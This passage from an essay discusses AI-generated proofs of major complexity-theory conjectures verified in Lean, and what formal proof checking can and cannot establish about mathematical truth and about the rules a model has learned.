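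In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a version for Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a well-known logic problem takes exponential time to solve. That proof also passed Lean, and Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

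These proofs count against the idea that a model's output is right only because people accept it. Mathematicians had to read and discuss the proofs before building on them, but the proofs were valid before anyone read them. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases, which no series of tests can do. Someone who doubts that a model can add thousand-digit numbers has to keep testing it, whereas a proof about all whole numbers leaves no untested number for a quus-like exception.

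People still choose the axioms and decide whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original conjecture. If it doesn't, a proof checker such as Lean will still accept a valid proof of it. Mathematicians also want a proof to credit earlier work and explain why the theorem is true, and Lean checks for neither. Tanswell and Berg can therefore accept everything a checker establishes and still expect mathematical practice to change.

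Checking a proof also does not show which rule the model has learned. The model may have found the proof by a method that fails on the next problem, and the checker will then reject the result without showing why. Ruling out unwelcome exceptions in the model itself would require a proof about its weights that covered every possible input. Nanda and colleagues could do the equivalent for their network by trying all 12,769 pairs, but a chatbot can receive too many different texts for anyone to try them all.
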